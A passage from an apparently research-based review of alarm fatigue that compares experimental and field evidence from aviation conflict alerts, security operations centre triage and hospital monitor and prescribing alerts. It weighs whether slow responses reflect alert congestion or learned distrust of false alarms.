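When the alert triggered more readily, the pilots' tracking error was about 11 per cent lower. They also detected conflicts much more accurately, which Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain. The pilots' attention appears to have moved from the traffic display to the flying. If the additional alerts had overloaded them, or if their concentration had worn down, their tracking should have become worse.

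Wickens and Colcombe explain the shift by distinguishing compliance, which means acting when an alert sounds, from reliance, which means carrying on with other work while it is silent. A careful pilot has to keep glancing at the traffic display if the alert misses one conflict in five. If it misses only about one in ten, the pilot can look less often and track more steadily. An alert system that rarely sounds can thus take up a lot of attention, because people have to look for what it misses. Raising the threshold to reduce alerts will not necessarily free a reviewer's time.

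The evidence that pilots complied less is weaker. Wickens and Colcombe found no overall difference in response time between the experiments. When the tracking was easy, and also when the alert had a middle level for uncertain cases, pilots took about a second longer to respond to the alert that went off more readily. With an ordinary on-off alert, compliance rose. The improvement in flying therefore seems to have come mainly from pilots relying on the alert's silence, and much less from their ignoring alerts they distrusted.

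A precision of 70 per cent is also far higher than most security or hospital alerts achieve. Wickens and Colcombe warn that the cry-wolf effect could be stronger where most alerts are false, as they are in some air traffic systems. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) investigated this possibility in the field in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*.

### The same number of security alerts, with more of them false

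Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, studied the effect of false alarms in computer security. They recruited 52 people through computing email lists, a university's security office and two security courses. Each participant played a junior analyst who had to either escalate alerts to a senior colleague or dismiss them. They excluded one person who failed an attention check, leaving 51.

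Every alert concerned "impossible travel", in which someone logs in to the same account from two distant cities within a short time. In one example, an account had logins from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. Participants saw the number of successful and failed logins, the type of internet provider in each city, and the estimated chance that the user had a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a person appear to be somewhere else. A playbook listed typical travel times and explained how to judge the evidence. Participants received no feedback during the main task and did not know how many alerts were false.

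Both groups judged 50 alerts. One group had 25 true and 25 false alerts, a false alarm ratio of 50 per cent, and the other had 7 true and 43 false, a ratio of 86 per cent.

| Result | 50% false | 86% false |
|---|---|---|
| Share of true alerts escalated, median | 83% | 86% |
| Share of true alerts escalated, mean | 78% | 69% |
| Precision of escalations, median | 80% | 33% |
| Precision of escalations, mean | 80% | 42% |
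| Share of all alerts judged correctly, mean | 75% | 76% |
| Time per alert, mean | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |

The differences in precision and time were statistically significant, but the difference in the share of true alerts caught was not.

The higher share of false alerts predicts nearly all of the fall in precision, even if people judged individual alerts just as well. The group whose alerts were 50 per cent false escalated 78 per cent of true alerts and judged 75 per cent of all alerts correctly, which implies that it escalated about 28 per cent of the false ones. If the group whose alerts were 86 per cent false had judged alerts in the same way, it would have escalated 5.5 of its 7 true alerts and 12 of its 43 false ones, for a precision of 31 per cent. Starting instead from the 50 per cent group's mean precision gives a prediction of 39 per cent. The 86 per cent group's actual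 median precision was 33 per cent and its mean was 42 per cent.

Layman and Roden offer two other explanations. The 86 per cent group may have seen too few true alerts to learn what they look like, and some participants may have escalated doubtful cases to be safe, as one described doing. But a more cautious group should have escalated a larger share of its false alerts, and the averages imply that this group escalated a slightly smaller share, about 23 per cent. Its members sent more false alerts to the senior analyst mainly because they received more.

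However, the extra time reduces the number of alerts an analyst can judge, from about 230 an hour at 15.6 seconds each to about 170 at 21.4 seconds. Replacing true alerts with false ones therefore reduced capacity by roughly a quarter, even though the number of alerts stayed the same. A drop in alert quality can create a backlog for a team that was just keeping up.

The cause of the slowdown is uncertain. Layman and Roden suggest, based on earlier research, that people verify more carefully when a system is unreliable. Another possibility is that these false alerts were harder. For that to explain the whole difference, a false alert would have to take about 24 seconds and a true one about 8, which is plausible. *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020) reports that 15 of the false alerts involved journeys within 20 minutes of the typical travel time, so a participant had to look up the time and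 then decide whether the trip was possible. Comparing the time spent on true and false alerts would help to settle the matter, but Layman and Roden did not do this.

The experiment also does not establish that false alerts have no effect on detection. With only seven true alerts in the 86 per cent group, each miss reduced a participant's score by 14 percentage points. The means differed by nine points, and 51 people are too few to rule out a real drop of that size.

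### Very rare attacks

In many SOCs, true alerts are much rarer than one in seven. Layman and Roden contrast their finding with an email experiment by Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in which people were worse at detecting malicious emails when these were rarer. Participants handled 300 emails in simulated clerical work, and 1, 5 or 20 per cent of the emails were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1 per cent.

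Everyone handled the same number of emails, so volume cannot explain the difference. The participants had not learned to distrust an alarm either, because no system had flagged the emails for them. People who rarely meet an attack probably stop expecting one, or their attention drifts between attacks. The experiment does not show which explanation is correct, and when attacks made up 1 per cent of the emails, each person faced only three.

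Layman and Roden suggest that detection may suffer only when true alerts are very rare, which would reconcile the two results. If so, an experiment with 86 per cent false alerts understates the danger in a SOC where 99 per cent are false. The comparison is loose, though, because someone answering routine emails has less reason to look for attacks than an analyst whose job is to judge alerts.

Experience of rare threats may also have lasting effects. Layman and Roden cite an experiment by Dutt and colleagues (2012), who trained some participants on alerts of which 52 per cent were threats and others on alerts of which 12 per cent were. Both groups then judged the same set of alerts, 32 per cent of which were threats. Those who had trained with more threats caught more of them and raised fewer false alarms. The difference must have come from the training, and it looks like a difference in skill,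 because people who had merely become more suspicious would have raised more false alarms.

### A noisier and a quieter SOC

Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues (2020), in *SAIBERSOC*, came closer to varying the number of alerts. They built a tool that inserts simulated attacks into the network traffic a SOC monitors, so researchers know what the analysts should find. To test it, they had 124 master's students work as junior analysts in 63 groups, mostly pairs. The students used the software of a real university SOC and saw alerts from traffic recorded during working hours.

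Half the groups used the default configuration, which had 19,731 active detection rules. For the others, the researchers switched off 2,753 of these rules, or 14 per cent. The disabled rules reported activities that companies commonly prohibit but this university did not, such as using chat programs or the Tor anonymity network. None of them would have detected either of the two attacks, so students had the same evidence of the attacks under both configurations.

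One attack imitated Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, and triggered several high-priority alerts. The other exploited a flaw in the Exim mail server and triggered only one. The students had 50 minutes to find both attacks. Groups with the quieter configuration reported the Mirai attack a little more often, 39 per cent against 31, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They reported the Exim attack about twice as often, 55 per cent against 28. Rosso and colleagues' figure of "three times more likely" is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities.

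Groups that found an attack explained how it had worked with similar accuracy under both configurations. The additional noise seems to have stopped students from noticing the attack, without making them worse at investigating it once they had. Congestion would produce this result if students spent their 50 minutes on irrelevant alerts and never reached the single Exim alert, while the Mirai attack gave them several chances to notice it. Rosso and colleagues likewise suggest that students with the noisy configuration had too many alerts or ran out of time.

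Rosso and colleagues removed only irrelevant alerts, so the quieter configuration also had higher precision. Shanmugham and colleagues' simulated hospital ward had the same flaw. Students who saw many pointless policy alerts may have begun to dismiss alerts in general, including the important one. Rosso and colleagues also report how many rules they switched off but not how many alerts this removed, and a few noisy rules can produce most of the alerts in a SOC.

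The students had an incentive to report as much as possible. They knew there would be at least one attack, could submit up to five reports, and earned part of an exam bonus for identifying an attacker, with no penalty for mistakes. The quieter groups submitted more reports overall (89 against 73), but most of the difference was in correct reports (29 against 19) rather than reports about other events (60 against 54). A greater willingness to report is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

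### Short sessions, students and a steady flow of alerts

These experiments lasted minutes or hours, whereas an analyst may work eight-hour shifts for years. Layman and Roden's participants finished the experiment, including training, in under an hour. They made decisions faster as the session went on, which could mean they were learning or tiring. Such short sessions provide little evidence about attention decline, and they may also understate distrust of alarms. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment without checks, the gap between responses to good and bad alarms widened from the first block of 100 containers to the second, and months of false alarms might widen it further.

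Most participants were students. Layman and Roden argue that this matters less for triage than for other security work, because many organisations have novices do the first sorting of alerts. However, experienced analysts might recognise common false alerts at a glance and spend less time on them. They could also be quicker to dismiss an unusual alert that resembles a common one.

No participant could cause a real accident or let in a real attacker. Manzey and colleagues paid bonuses of up to €15, and Layman and Roden gave course credit or entry to a gift card raffle regardless of performance. Higher stakes might make people check more alerts, but they can also make it riskier to leave other work to do so. A nurse who leaves one infant to check an alarm for another has more to lose than a student who falls behind on arithmetic.

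These experiments provide limited evidence about congestion because of how the researchers presented the alerts. Layman and Roden gave both groups 50 alerts and as much time as they wanted, so no alert could crowd out another. Aircraft appeared at the same rate in both of Wickens and Colcombe's experiments. Manzey and colleagues put their students under time pressure, but by adding a different task. None of the experiments tested congestion directly, which would require keeping the share of true alerts constant while sending more and more alerts, each with a deadline, until people could no longer keep up.

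## Hospital records of alarms and responses

Nurses work around alarms for years, with real patients at risk and other tasks to do, and no laboratory experiment has reproduced those conditions. Hospital monitors can log every alarm, so researchers can count them fairly easily. Finding out how nurses responded is much harder, and few researchers have tried.

### Two and a half million alarms in a month

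For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues collected every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients that month. The monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms, or about 1,250 a day for each occupied bed.

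Most of the alarms made no sound. Drew and colleagues included text messages that appear silently on the screen, because nurses notice these and have to decide whether something is wrong. About 538,000 of the messages reported only that the heart signal was noisy. There were 381,560 audible alarms, or 187 a day for each occupied bed. A nurse caring for two patients would hear one of their alarms about every four minutes.

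The alarms were very unevenly spread. One patient with a persistently irregular heart rhythm set off more than 30,000 in six days, an average of 211 an hour. About half were for the irregular rhythm and the rest were for a heart rate above 130, though this patient's rate averaged 130 to 135. The nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and turned the rhythm alarm into a silent message, but did not. One nurse can therefore be swamped while a colleague at the next bed has little to do, and this difference can't be seen in a unit's average.

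Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 of the audible heart-rhythm alarms against the recorded signals and judged 88.8 per cent of them false. However, a single patient produced 45 per cent of the alarms they checked. This patient's heart signal was so weak in most leads that the monitor kept failing to count beats. The false alarm rate therefore depends heavily on that patient's condition as well as on the monitors.

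Few of the true alarms called for treatment. The monitors raised 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal, and 502 were true. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, only 12 of the episodes behind these true alarms lasted 30 seconds, the duration at which guidelines recommend treatment. Those 12 episodes occurred in six patients, five of whom died.

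Despite its title, the study by Drew and colleagues measured alarms, not fatigue. It did not record how quickly anyone responded, so its figures show the demand on nurses' attention but not how well the nurses met it.

Other hospitals also find that few alarms need action. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine and colleagues, 2016) found that the actionable share ranged from under 1 to 36 per cent in studies published up to April 2015. It was 1 per cent on a children's ward and 20 to 36 per cent on adult wards. Klopfenstein and colleagues cite studies in which fewer than 23 per cent of intensive care alarms were actionable. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review from August 2026, reports that 72 to 99 per cent of alarms were non-actionable in earlier studies, and up to 94 per cent in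 recent reviews. These two newer publications summarise other people's research, so they are weak evidence on whether monitors have improved.

*Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, a 2026 study from a Kenyan neonatal unit, reports 565,413 monitor alarms, 87 per cent of which lasted 30 seconds or less. Many of these short alarms probably needed no action, but short alarms are not always trivial. Joshi and colleagues point out that brief drops in a premature infant's oxygen often come in clusters, which suggests that the infant is slow to recover.

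### Thirty-eight nurses on camera

The most detailed record of responses comes from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, where Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children on a medical unit between July 2014 and November 2015. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports their results. According to the hospital's summary, *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, the team matched 551 hours of video to the monitors' alarm logs and measured how long nurses took to respond when an alarm sounded while they were out of the room.

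The monitors raised 11,745 alarms, about 21 an hour for each child. Only 50, or one in 235, were actionable. The median response time was 10.4 minutes after adjusting for other factors, and the hospital's summary gives an average of seven minutes. But the average for actionable alarms alone was under one minute.

Several circumstances predicted a faster or slower response:

| Circumstance | Faster response | Slower response |
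|---|---|---|
| Type of alarm | Lethal heart rhythm: 1.2 minutes | Any other: 10.4 minutes |
| Nurse's assignment | One child: 3.5 minutes | Larger assignment: 10.6 minutes |
| Nurse's experience | Under a year: 4.4 minutes | A year or more: 8.8 minutes |
| Child's medical service | Complex care: 5.3 minutes | Other: 11.1 minutes |
| Child's earlier alarms | Some needed intervention: 5.5 minutes | None did: 10.7 minutes |
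| Family at the bedside | Absent: 6.3 minutes | Present: 11.7 minutes |

Nurses also became slower with each hour of the shift. The number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference.

The fast response to actionable alarms counts against any explanation in which nurses stop noticing alarms. Nurses whose concentration had worn down, or who had come to distrust every alarm equally, would have answered the important ones slowly too. These nurses were evidently telling alarms apart, and Bonafide and colleagues think they used rules of thumb to judge how likely an alarm was to be life-threatening. Most of the table fits this idea. A lethal-rhythm alarm, a medically complex child and an earlier alarm that needed treatment all make danger more likely. A parent at the bedside can call for help, which makes it safer to wait.

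Nurses may still distrust alarms more selectively, having learned that a particular child's alarms, or a particular type of alarm, seldom matter. They may also face more alarms than they can answer, in which case they will go to the most dangerous ones first and the delays will fall mainly on alarms that can wait. If the child needed nothing, a ten-minute delay may have done no harm.

Nurses assigned more than one child took three times as long to respond as nurses assigned only one. They may have had less time, but hospitals also tend to assign a nurse to a single child when that child is very ill, and a nurse with one patient is more likely to be near the room. Either of these could shorten the response even if the nurse was no less busy.

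Response time can also affect whether an alarm counts as actionable, which creates a circularity. In an earlier study by the same group, an alarm was actionable if it led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or if it should have led to either but staff missed or misread it. Suppose a child's oxygen level drops for two minutes and then recovers unaided. A nurse who arrives after 30 seconds may give oxygen, which makes the alarm actionable, while one who arrives after ten minutes finds nothing to treat. If the 2017 study used a similar definition, some alarms counted as actionable because the nurse came quickly. Including missed alarms reduces this problem only if reviewers can tell from the video that someone should have acted.

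An average over so few alarms can also hide a dangerous delay. Nurses were probably already in the room for some of the 50. If they were outside for 20 and took under a minute on average to respond to those, the delays totaled less than 20 minutes, but one of them could have lasted 15.

New nurses responded twice as fast as experienced ones. Experienced nurses may have gradually learned to distrust alarms, or they may be better at recognising harmless ones. Intensive care nurses interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* described this kind of skill, judging urgency from an alarm's tone and colour and from the patient's condition. If the cause were distrust rather than skill, experienced nurses would also be slower to respond to actionable alarms, but fifty actionable alarms are too few to test this.

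Nurses respond more slowly as the shift goes on, perhaps because their attention declines, because unfinished work piles up, or because by the eighth hour they have learned which of a child's alarms are harmless.

### Do earlier alarms slow later responses?

The group's pilot study had found the opposite, so it was a surprise that recent non-actionable alarms made no difference. For the pilot, *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children, half of them in intensive care and half on a general ward. They counted the non-actionable alarms each child had set off in the previous two hours and used a statistical model to estimate the nurse's response time to the next potentially critical alarm.

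| Non-actionable alarms from the same child in the previous two hours | Response time, intensive care | Response time, ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The unmodelled ward data show a less consistent pattern. After 80 or more alarms, the median response time was 8.3 minutes, slightly shorter than the 9.8 minutes after fewer than 30. But the 75th percentile was 57.6 minutes, compared with 17.8. The longer delays were limited to a minority of alarms, some of which went unanswered for an hour or more. Only 58 alarms were in the group with 80 or more earlier alarms, so one or two children whose nurse was busy elsewhere could account for much of the difference.

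The pilot was too small to adjust for the nurses' workload or the severity of the children's illnesses. The larger 2017 study could adjust for more of these differences and found no association. Most likely, something the pilot did not adjust for, such as a hectic afternoon, both raised the number of alarms and kept nurses away.

But the later result does not rule out learned distrust. More than 99 per cent of the alarms in the 2017 study were non-actionable, so counting non-actionable alarms was practically the same as counting all alarms. The study therefore tested whether the volume of recent alarms matters, and finding no effect is evidence against congestion over a two-hour period. It provides little evidence about the effect of precision, because precision hardly varied. Nurses who have heard almost nothing but non-actionable alarms for years may have stopped trusting them long ago,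 and two more hours would change little. That distrust could explain the ten-minute median without showing up in a comparison of two-hour periods.

Paine and colleagues reviewed the evidence before the 2017 study appeared and found 24 observational studies of monitor alarms. Nine reported on responses, and only two related response time to the number of alarms. One was the Philadelphia pilot. In the other, Voepel-Lewis and colleagues (2013) studied low-oxygen alarms on an adult surgical ward. Nurses took 57.6 seconds to respond to patients in the quarter with the most alarms, 45.4 seconds for those with the fewest, and 42.3 seconds for those in between. Exposure to false alarms was not associated with response time.

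Response times varied with the number of alarms but not with their quality, which is the pattern congestion would produce. However, the largest difference was about 15 seconds and barely reached statistical significance, and the patients with the fewest alarms did not get the fastest response.

Paine and colleagues rated the quality of the studies as generally low, and only four of the 24 met their criteria for a lower risk of bias. They concluded that there "appears to be a relationship" between alarm exposure and response time, and that alarm fatigue could be the cause. Bonafide was an author of both the review and the pilot. His group's larger study later failed to find the same relationship, so the evidence is now weaker than the review's cautious conclusion suggests.

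Later publications have not filled the gap. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, a 2023 analysis of one unit's alarm data, notes that people generally accept that a higher alarm load increases fatigue, but that evidence for the exact relationship is lacking. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. Thirty of them found mainly negative effects, including staff ignoring alarms or switching them off. Several of these studies attribute the problems to alerts that were both frequent and unreliable, so it is unclear whether frequency or unreliability was responsible.

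Cost is one reason for the shortage of evidence. Joshi and colleagues cite an estimate that recording and analysing each hour of video costs more than $300. At that price, the 551 hours from Philadelphia would have cost over $165,000.

### Ten infants in private rooms

Joshi and colleagues used a small, cheap computer to photograph the infant's room every five seconds. They recorded about 2,400 hours from ten infants in the Dutch neonatal unit, during which 5,451 critical alarms sounded, and gave a questionnaire to 56 nurses. Most of the nurses considered most critical alarms relevant, but only 23 per cent said they went straight to the room when one sounded.

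As in Philadelphia, the nurses were selective. The odds that a nurse would arrive within 90 seconds were 47 per cent higher for a slow-heartbeat alarm than for a low-oxygen alarm, and 65 per cent lower for a ventilator alarm. The odds rose by 15 per cent for every 20 seconds the alarm lasted. Differences between infants accounted for 30 per cent of the variation in responses. Nurses came less often to infants with chronic lung disease, whose low-oxygen alarms seldom need action, and more often to infants with acute conditions such as sepsis or a brain haemorrhage.

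Among the ten infants, those with more critical alarms were not consistently less likely to get a prompt response. The infants had between about 0.6 and 5.6 critical alarms an hour. When no nurse was in the room, one arrived within 90 seconds for about 17 per cent of alarms from the infant with the most alarms and about 10 per cent from the infant with the fewest. The figure was about 28 per cent for another infant with nearly as many alarms as the busiest one, and the highest figure, about 48 per cent, was for an infant with sepsis. The infant's condition seems to have mattered more than the number of alarms, though such a small sample could hide a modest effect of volume.

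The alarm load in this unit was also fairly light. A typical infant had between one and two critical alarms an hour, so a nurse with two infants would receive about three. Nurses still left about three quarters of out-of-room alarms unanswered for at least 90 seconds. Response rates can therefore be low even when alarms alone are too few to fill a nurse's time. But the nurses had other work, and they reported responding more slowly when they were caring for another infant or preparing medicines.

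Many of the Dutch nurses said they responded faster when parents were in the room, but the nurses filmed in Philadelphia took nearly twice as long to respond when family were present. Nurses may misjudge their own behaviour, or parents' presence may affect nurses differently in the two hospitals.

Shanmugham and colleagues measured workload in their simulated ward by asking participants to rate how demanding the session felt. The average rating was 57.6 in the group with 18 alarms and 52.4 in the group with 11. Across all 30 participants, those who reported a higher workload tended to address a smaller share of their alarms, with a correlation of −0.54.

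The correlation between workload and response rate adds little to the comparison between the groups as evidence that workload reduces responses. The participants with more alarms had higher workload scores and lower response rates. These group differences alone would produce a correlation of about −0.5, even if workload had no effect on responses within either group.

### Warnings that doctors override

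Many hospitals and clinics have software that warns doctors when they are about to prescribe a drug that may interact badly with another or cause an allergic reaction, and doctors can accept or override the warning. Ancker and colleagues cite a review that found override rates of 49 to 96 per cent. In their own data from New York, clinicians accepted fewer than 1 per cent of drug alerts. The median clinician received 966 drug alerts a year and accepted none of them. Clinicians accepted reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and screening, more often, at a median rate of 19 per cent.

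Overriding an alert is different from failing to notice it. A doctor may read the warning and override it because the patient has taken both drugs safely for years. Ancker and colleagues accept that many overrides are justified, and they could not identify the unjustified ones. High override rates are therefore poor evidence of fatigue.

The evidence on whether more alerts lead to more overrides is mixed. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review from July 2026, describes a study of British hospitals by Slight and colleagues. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported a greater loss of vigilance than those who received fewer than 10, and had higher override rates. The study relied partly on nurses' self-reports and compared different nurses at one point in time. But the older review that Ancker and colleagues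 cite found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden.

Miller and colleagues (2011) avoided the problem of justified overrides by having expert reviewers decide which overrides of drug-interaction alerts were inappropriate. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that appeared at the same time. This suggests that unimportant alerts crowd out important ones, but they also lower the average quality of the alerts doctors see, so doctors' distrust of alerts could have the same effect.

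Ancker and colleagues came close to directly testing congestion against learned neglect because they measured several things that usually change together. The number of reminders per visit indicates how many clinicians have to handle in the same few minutes. The share of repeats roughly measures how uninformative the reminders are. The months since a reminder was introduced show how long clinicians have had to get used to it.

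Acceptance was 30 per cent lower for each additional reminder per visit, so clinicians accepted roughly the same number per visit whether the system showed them two, three or four. Going from two reminders to three multiplies the number shown by 1.5 and the acceptance rate by 0.7, so the number accepted rises by only 5 per cent. Going from three to four lowers the number accepted by about 7 per cent.

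This pattern would appear if clinicians had a fixed amount of attention for reminders, but also if each visit had a fixed number of good reminders. If only about one reminder per visit is worth accepting, careful clinicians with plenty of time will accept one however many appear. Choosing between these explanations would require someone to judge each reminder, which was not feasible with more than a million of them.

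Responses to repeated alerts look more like settled decisions than fatigue. If a clinician had overridden a reminder the first time it appeared for a patient, the chance of overriding a repeat that year was 88 per cent, compared with 52 per cent if the clinician had accepted the first one. For drug alerts the figures were 99.9 and 58 per cent. A clinician who has already judged a drug combination safe for a patient learns nothing from the same warning three months later.

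Nurse practitioners, who can prescribe drugs, were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug alert, even after adjustment for patient complexity and the number of alerts they received. Lack of time does not readily explain this difference. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners follow guidelines more closely, or have less training in pharmacology and so learn more from the alerts.

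The test for desensitisation over time, in which only acceptance of the influenza reminder peaked early and then fell, was weaker than it appears. These clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year in a record system that the clinics had used since 2003. If they had already learned to dismiss reminders in general, they would have dismissed a new one from its first day, and the test would have found no decline in acceptance. Embi and Leonard (2012) did find that responses to alerts asking doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to about 35 per cent over 36 weeks.

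Cause and effect may also run in the other direction. If a reminder keeps returning until someone acts on it, clinicians who ignore reminders will see more of them at each visit, and more of these will be repeats. This could produce both of the main associations without congestion or distrust. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians' averages, so they could not check whether the same clinician accepted fewer reminders at a visit with many than at a visit with few.

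### What observation cannot separate

When several patients deteriorate or arrive at once, their monitors sound more often, and the nurse also has more drugs to prepare and more relatives to speak to. The nurse will respond more slowly at such times even if the alarms themselves have no effect. Researchers can adjust for the number of patients per nurse, but this measures only part of the workload. Ancker and colleagues had no information on interruptions or time pressure.

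Severe illness has the opposite effect. Sicker patients set off more alarms, and more of them are true, so nurses have good reason to hurry. Nurses also spend more time in these patients' rooms. In the Dutch unit, a nurse was already present for 52 to 58 per cent of the alarms from the three infants with severe acute illnesses, compared with 17 to 42 per cent for the other seven. Studies of response time leave these alarms out because there is no delay to measure, so they exclude much of the attention the sickest patients receive.

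Workload therefore makes a high number of alarms look more harmful than it is, and severity makes it look less harmful. These two biases may have cancelled out in a study that finds no relationship between alarms and response times, and workload may fully explain the relationship in a study that finds one.

Response times also don't show whether frequent alarms leave nurses less time for other work. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a 2020 review, cites an estimate that intensive care nurses spend 35 per cent of their working time responding to alarms. If that is even roughly right, nurses could answer every alarm promptly and still have much less time for the rest of their work.

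Studying how one patient's alarms affect a nurse's response to another's would help distinguish congestion from distrust. An additional alarm from one child takes up the nurse's time but gives no reason to distrust the monitor of the child next door. If the nurse then responds more slowly to the second child, congestion is the more likely cause. Distrust is more likely if the nurse becomes slower only for the first child.

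*The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, published in November 2026, notes that nurses often face alarms from different patients at once and must choose between them, so suitable cases should be common. But in the Philadelphia pilot, researchers counted only earlier alarms from the same child, and they filmed two of a nurse's patients at the same time on only three occasions. This comparison could still mislead if both children's alarms increased during the same busy hour, unless researchers decided at random which alarms reached the nurse.

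## Records from security centres and control rooms

Security operations centres write reports on the intrusions they confirm, and air traffic control keeps radar records of where aircraft went, so researchers in these fields can compare alerts with what happened next. Hospital logs usually record how many alarms sounded but seldom which of them mattered.

### Four years of alerts at one security centre

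Few SOCs let outsiders study their alerts. One exception is the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where the 2021 database intrusion described earlier took place. Its network has more than 17,000 users, and nine people work in its SOC. Yang and colleagues analysed 115.6 million alerts that the centre's network monitor raised between April 2018 and July 2022, along with reports on 227 successful attacks since 2002.

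The monitor raised an average of 134,000 alerts a day until August 2020 and 24,000 from December 2020. By then the staff had improved their rules and installed a router that automatically blocks addresses whose behaviour matches well-known attack patterns. The router dealt with 45 per cent of the later alerts, leaving about 13,800 a day. Other tools also raised alerts, so the total workload was higher.

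Yang and colleagues sorted the 14.4 million alerts from the later period by cause:

| Cause of the alert | Number of alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

The 1,114 alerts in the top row came from only three attacks, and 1,101 of them came from the database intrusion. The 0.01 per cent therefore depends almost entirely on one attacker. If that attacker had set off only a few alerts, the share would have been about a hundred times smaller, but the staff would still have had three attacks to find.

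The shares for failed attacks and benign triggers are minimums. Yang and colleagues counted an attack as failed only if the router had blocked it, and a trigger as benign only if they had clear evidence. Finding that evidence took a lot of manual work with two of the SOC's analysts. About 2.7 million benign triggers came from outside firms that the SOC used to test its defences, and another 2.6 million were reports of failures in the logging system.

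The SOC's records of legitimate activity were incomplete. The most persistent "attacker" in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the router but not documented. An analyst who doesn't know that a scan is authorised has to spend time finding out, so poor documentation adds work even if the number of alerts stays the same.

### Could nine people examine every alert?

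In Layman and Roden's experiment, participants took an average of 21.4 seconds per alert when 86 per cent of the alerts were false. At that speed, 24,000 alerts a day would take about 143 hours, and 134,000 would take about 797 hours. Nine people working eight-hour shifts have a total of 72 hours, enough for about 12,000 alerts.

This calculation is only illustrative. The 13,800 alerts a day that the router left would take 82 hours, not much more than the 72 hours that nine staff would have. Filtering out the logging failures as well might bring the total below 72 hours. But the staff have less time than that, because not all nine do triage and they don't all work every day.

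Staff also have to investigate the attacks they find. Investigations of the 28 attacks since 2016 with usable dates lasted 53 calendar days on average. Some of those days were spent waiting for other teams, so the average does not show how many hours the work took away from triage. Sixty-five per cent of the attacks with named investigators needed at least two analysts.

The result depends most on the time per alert, which Yang and colleagues did not measure. If each alert took five minutes, as in Erbacher's calculation, even the 13,800 alerts would take about 1,150 hours. The conclusion for the earlier period is firmer, because the staff would have had less than two seconds per alert to get through 134,000 in 72 hours. They must have dealt with most of them in groups or not at all.

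### Attacks found and attacks missed

Despite this volume, the SOC found most of the known attacks quickly. Of the 96 attacks since 2002 with a recorded start and discovery, staff detected 63 (66 per cent) on the day they began. Some early attacks went unnoticed for more than 300 days, but since 2011 staff have detected almost all of them on the first day. In 2010 and 2011 the centre hired more security staff, improved its logging and introduced two-factor authentication, so the faster detection can't be credited to staffing alone.

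Eleven of the attacks occurred during the period covered by the alert data, and the network monitor's alerts led staff to seven of them. Complete alert counts survive for five:

| Attack | Alerts it caused | All alerts that day |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen account, then scanning | 22 | 163,878 |
| Previously unknown software flaw, then scanning | 18 | 124,154 |
| Open port used to flood other machines | 12 | 17,946 |
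| Database intrusion | 1,101 | 17,839 |
| Cryptocurrency mining from an internal account | 1 | 24,921 |

An attack that causes several alerts gives staff several chances to notice it. If staff had looked at a random 12,000 of the 163,878 alerts on the day of the stolen account, they would have had about a four in five chance of seeing at least one of the 22 relevant alerts, though they would still have had to recognise it.

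The mining alert was one of almost 25,000, and a random sample of 12,000 would have missed it about half the time. But the staff had written a rule for this activity after the monitor missed an earlier mining attack. An analyst can pick out a rare and specific alert without reading all the others. Yang and colleagues also found that all three attacks since December 2020 produced unusually rare combinations of alerts, which suggests that software could rank alerts by rarity. Three attacks are too few to show how well this would work.

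The network monitor could not have detected the other four attacks, because it had no rule for anything the attackers did. They stole small amounts of data, sent a few phishing emails or mined cryptocurrency. Users found two of these attacks, and outside parties or other tools found the rest. The staff did not overlook a relevant alert in any of the four, so more time or more trust in the monitor would not have helped.

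These records probably overstate the staff's success. If analysts ignored an alert and nobody else discovered the intrusion, that intrusion would not be counted among the eleven attacks. Its alerts would be among the 3.4 million with unknown causes, and Yang and colleagues accept that some of those could have come from missed attacks.

The fall from 134,000 to 24,000 alerts a day does not show whether congestion had caused staff to miss attacks. The monitor's alerts led staff to four of the eight attacks before the fall and to all three after it. But the four missed earlier had triggered no relevant alerts, so having fewer alerts would not have helped staff find them.

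The times at which staff discovered attacks are better evidence that a shortage of people mattered. Attacks began more often outside working hours, but staff discovered most of them during working hours, with a peak between 8 and 10 a.m. They discovered the most on Mondays and the fewest on Sundays. The SOC operates day and night, but fewer people are available outside working hours. In the database intrusion, the first alert came at 3:44 a.m. and an analyst cut the server off at 7:11. By then the server had produced far more alerts than the four-hour average of 0.14 per machine.

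Thin staffing or tiredness is a more likely reason for such delays than distrust of alerts, which should not vary much with the hour. Users report some attacks and are asleep at night, which could also explain the pattern. Only about 90 attacks over 20 years have times precise enough for this comparison, and many of them happened before the improvements of 2010 and 2011.

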